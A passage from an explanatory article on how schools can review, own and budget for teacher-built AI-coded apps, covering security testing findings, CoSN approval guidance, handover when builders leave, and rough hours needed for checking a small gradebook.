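The worst flaw was a secret written into the code, which let anyone forge a login and take over any account. Only manual testing confirmed this flaw and some others. The most severe alarm from the automatic tools was false. A school that relied on one scanner would therefore have had a misleading picture of these apps.

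A professional test usually costs thousands of dollars, which is hard to justify for one class's seating planner. It also doesn't check whether grades are correct, though it can confirm that only the right pupil sees each one.

### When a prototype becomes a live tool

CoSN recommends requiring review for production tools but not for prototypes. A prototype uses invented or de-identified data, does not connect to district systems, is not a required part of lessons, and stays within a small group. It becomes a production tool once it involves real students, staff, data, decisions or routine work. CoSN compares this to a teacher who may tinker with her own car in the garage, but not with a school bus that has children on board.

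For live tools, CoSN suggests that districts ask at least:

- what problem the tool solves and who will use it
- whether it handles student or staff data, and whether it needs logins or access to district systems
- where the code runs, and which outside services, AI models and code libraries it depends on
- whether anyone has reviewed its security and whether it meets accessibility expectations
- who maintains it, who approves updates, and how the district will retire it.

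None of these questions is about whether the tool gives correct results. To check that, a district could also ask for the written rules and the known-answer tests.

CoSN also wants approval to be quick, with a short form, office hours and a clear deadline for a reply, because staff may avoid a slow or confusing process. Guhlin predicts that a ban would push the apps onto personal laptops, where nobody can see them. His form takes five minutes and covers what the tool does, what data it uses, where that data is, and who takes over if the builder leaves.

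He would then sort tools by the data they use. Tools with only public data would get a quick look, those with staff data an IT review and a named owner, and those with student records a full review and a security sign-off. The advice is sensible and comes from experienced people, but nobody seems to have measured whether such a process gets more tools reported or catches more faults.

### When the builder leaves

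A tool needs someone to look after it for as long as anyone uses it. Guhlin describes what happens when the builder moves to another campus and nobody else knows the password, the code or how the tool connects to other systems. He advises naming an owner and a backup before the tool goes live.

Basgen and Frain build all of Emerson's apps in one shared environment, with the same login system, activity logs and record of changes, so that a backup person can find their way around an unfamiliar app. Given the plan and the code, the AI system can explain a component or trace why someone made a decision. It is worse at cleanup, and leaves replaced code in place until a person deletes it.

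Most schools have no such environment, but a teacher can create the tool under a school account and keep the written rules and test pupils with it. Whoever takes over can then run the test pupils through it at the start of each year and after any change to the code or the school's policy. If nobody takes over, the school should export the records it must keep, delete the rest, cancel the secret keys and close the link.

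### What checking costs

Nobody seems to have timed teachers doing these checks, so the hours below are rough guesses for one small gradebook.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Building the tool | 3 |
| Replacing names with codes | 0.25 |
| Writing the rules | 1 |
| Working out and running ten test pupils | 1.5 |
| Comparing grades with the old method | 4 |
| A colleague's review | 1 |
| A separate AI's review, including sorting its findings | 1 |
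| Total | 11.75 |

A tool that saves a teacher 20 minutes a week saves 12 hours over a 36-week school year. That is barely more than the work it takes in the first year, most of which is checking. In later years, rerunning the tests and updating the rules might take only an hour or two. Sharing the tool helps even more, since five teachers with the same grading policy would save 60 hours a year between them from one set of checks.

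Larger tools take longer to make up for the time spent checking them. *SchoolTrips* took more than 56 hours to test and correct, so a group of colleagues who together saved two hours a week would need more than 28 weeks to recover that time. Its builder was not a complete beginner. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, she had taken an online Google AI course and made more than 20 things with Google's AI.

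Colleges and districts can save much more. *How AI Coding Changes IT* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) reports that one Emerson system, which manages access to accounts, saved $52,754 in vendor costs within a few months. It puts the AI subscriptions for that system and another at about $1,000, although building the two also took a few months of work. Basgen and Frain call themselves non-developers, but Basgen is a vice president responsible for technology, so neither started from a teacher's position.

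K-12 Dive reports that the Peninsula district will probably drop subscriptions including Informed K12, which handles human resources and finance paperwork. When a homemade tool replaces a contract like that, a professional security test would cost only part of the savings. A teacher who builds her own tool has no contract to cancel, so if the tool would need that test before it could safely hold pupils' records, she is usually better off using the gradebook the school already pays for.
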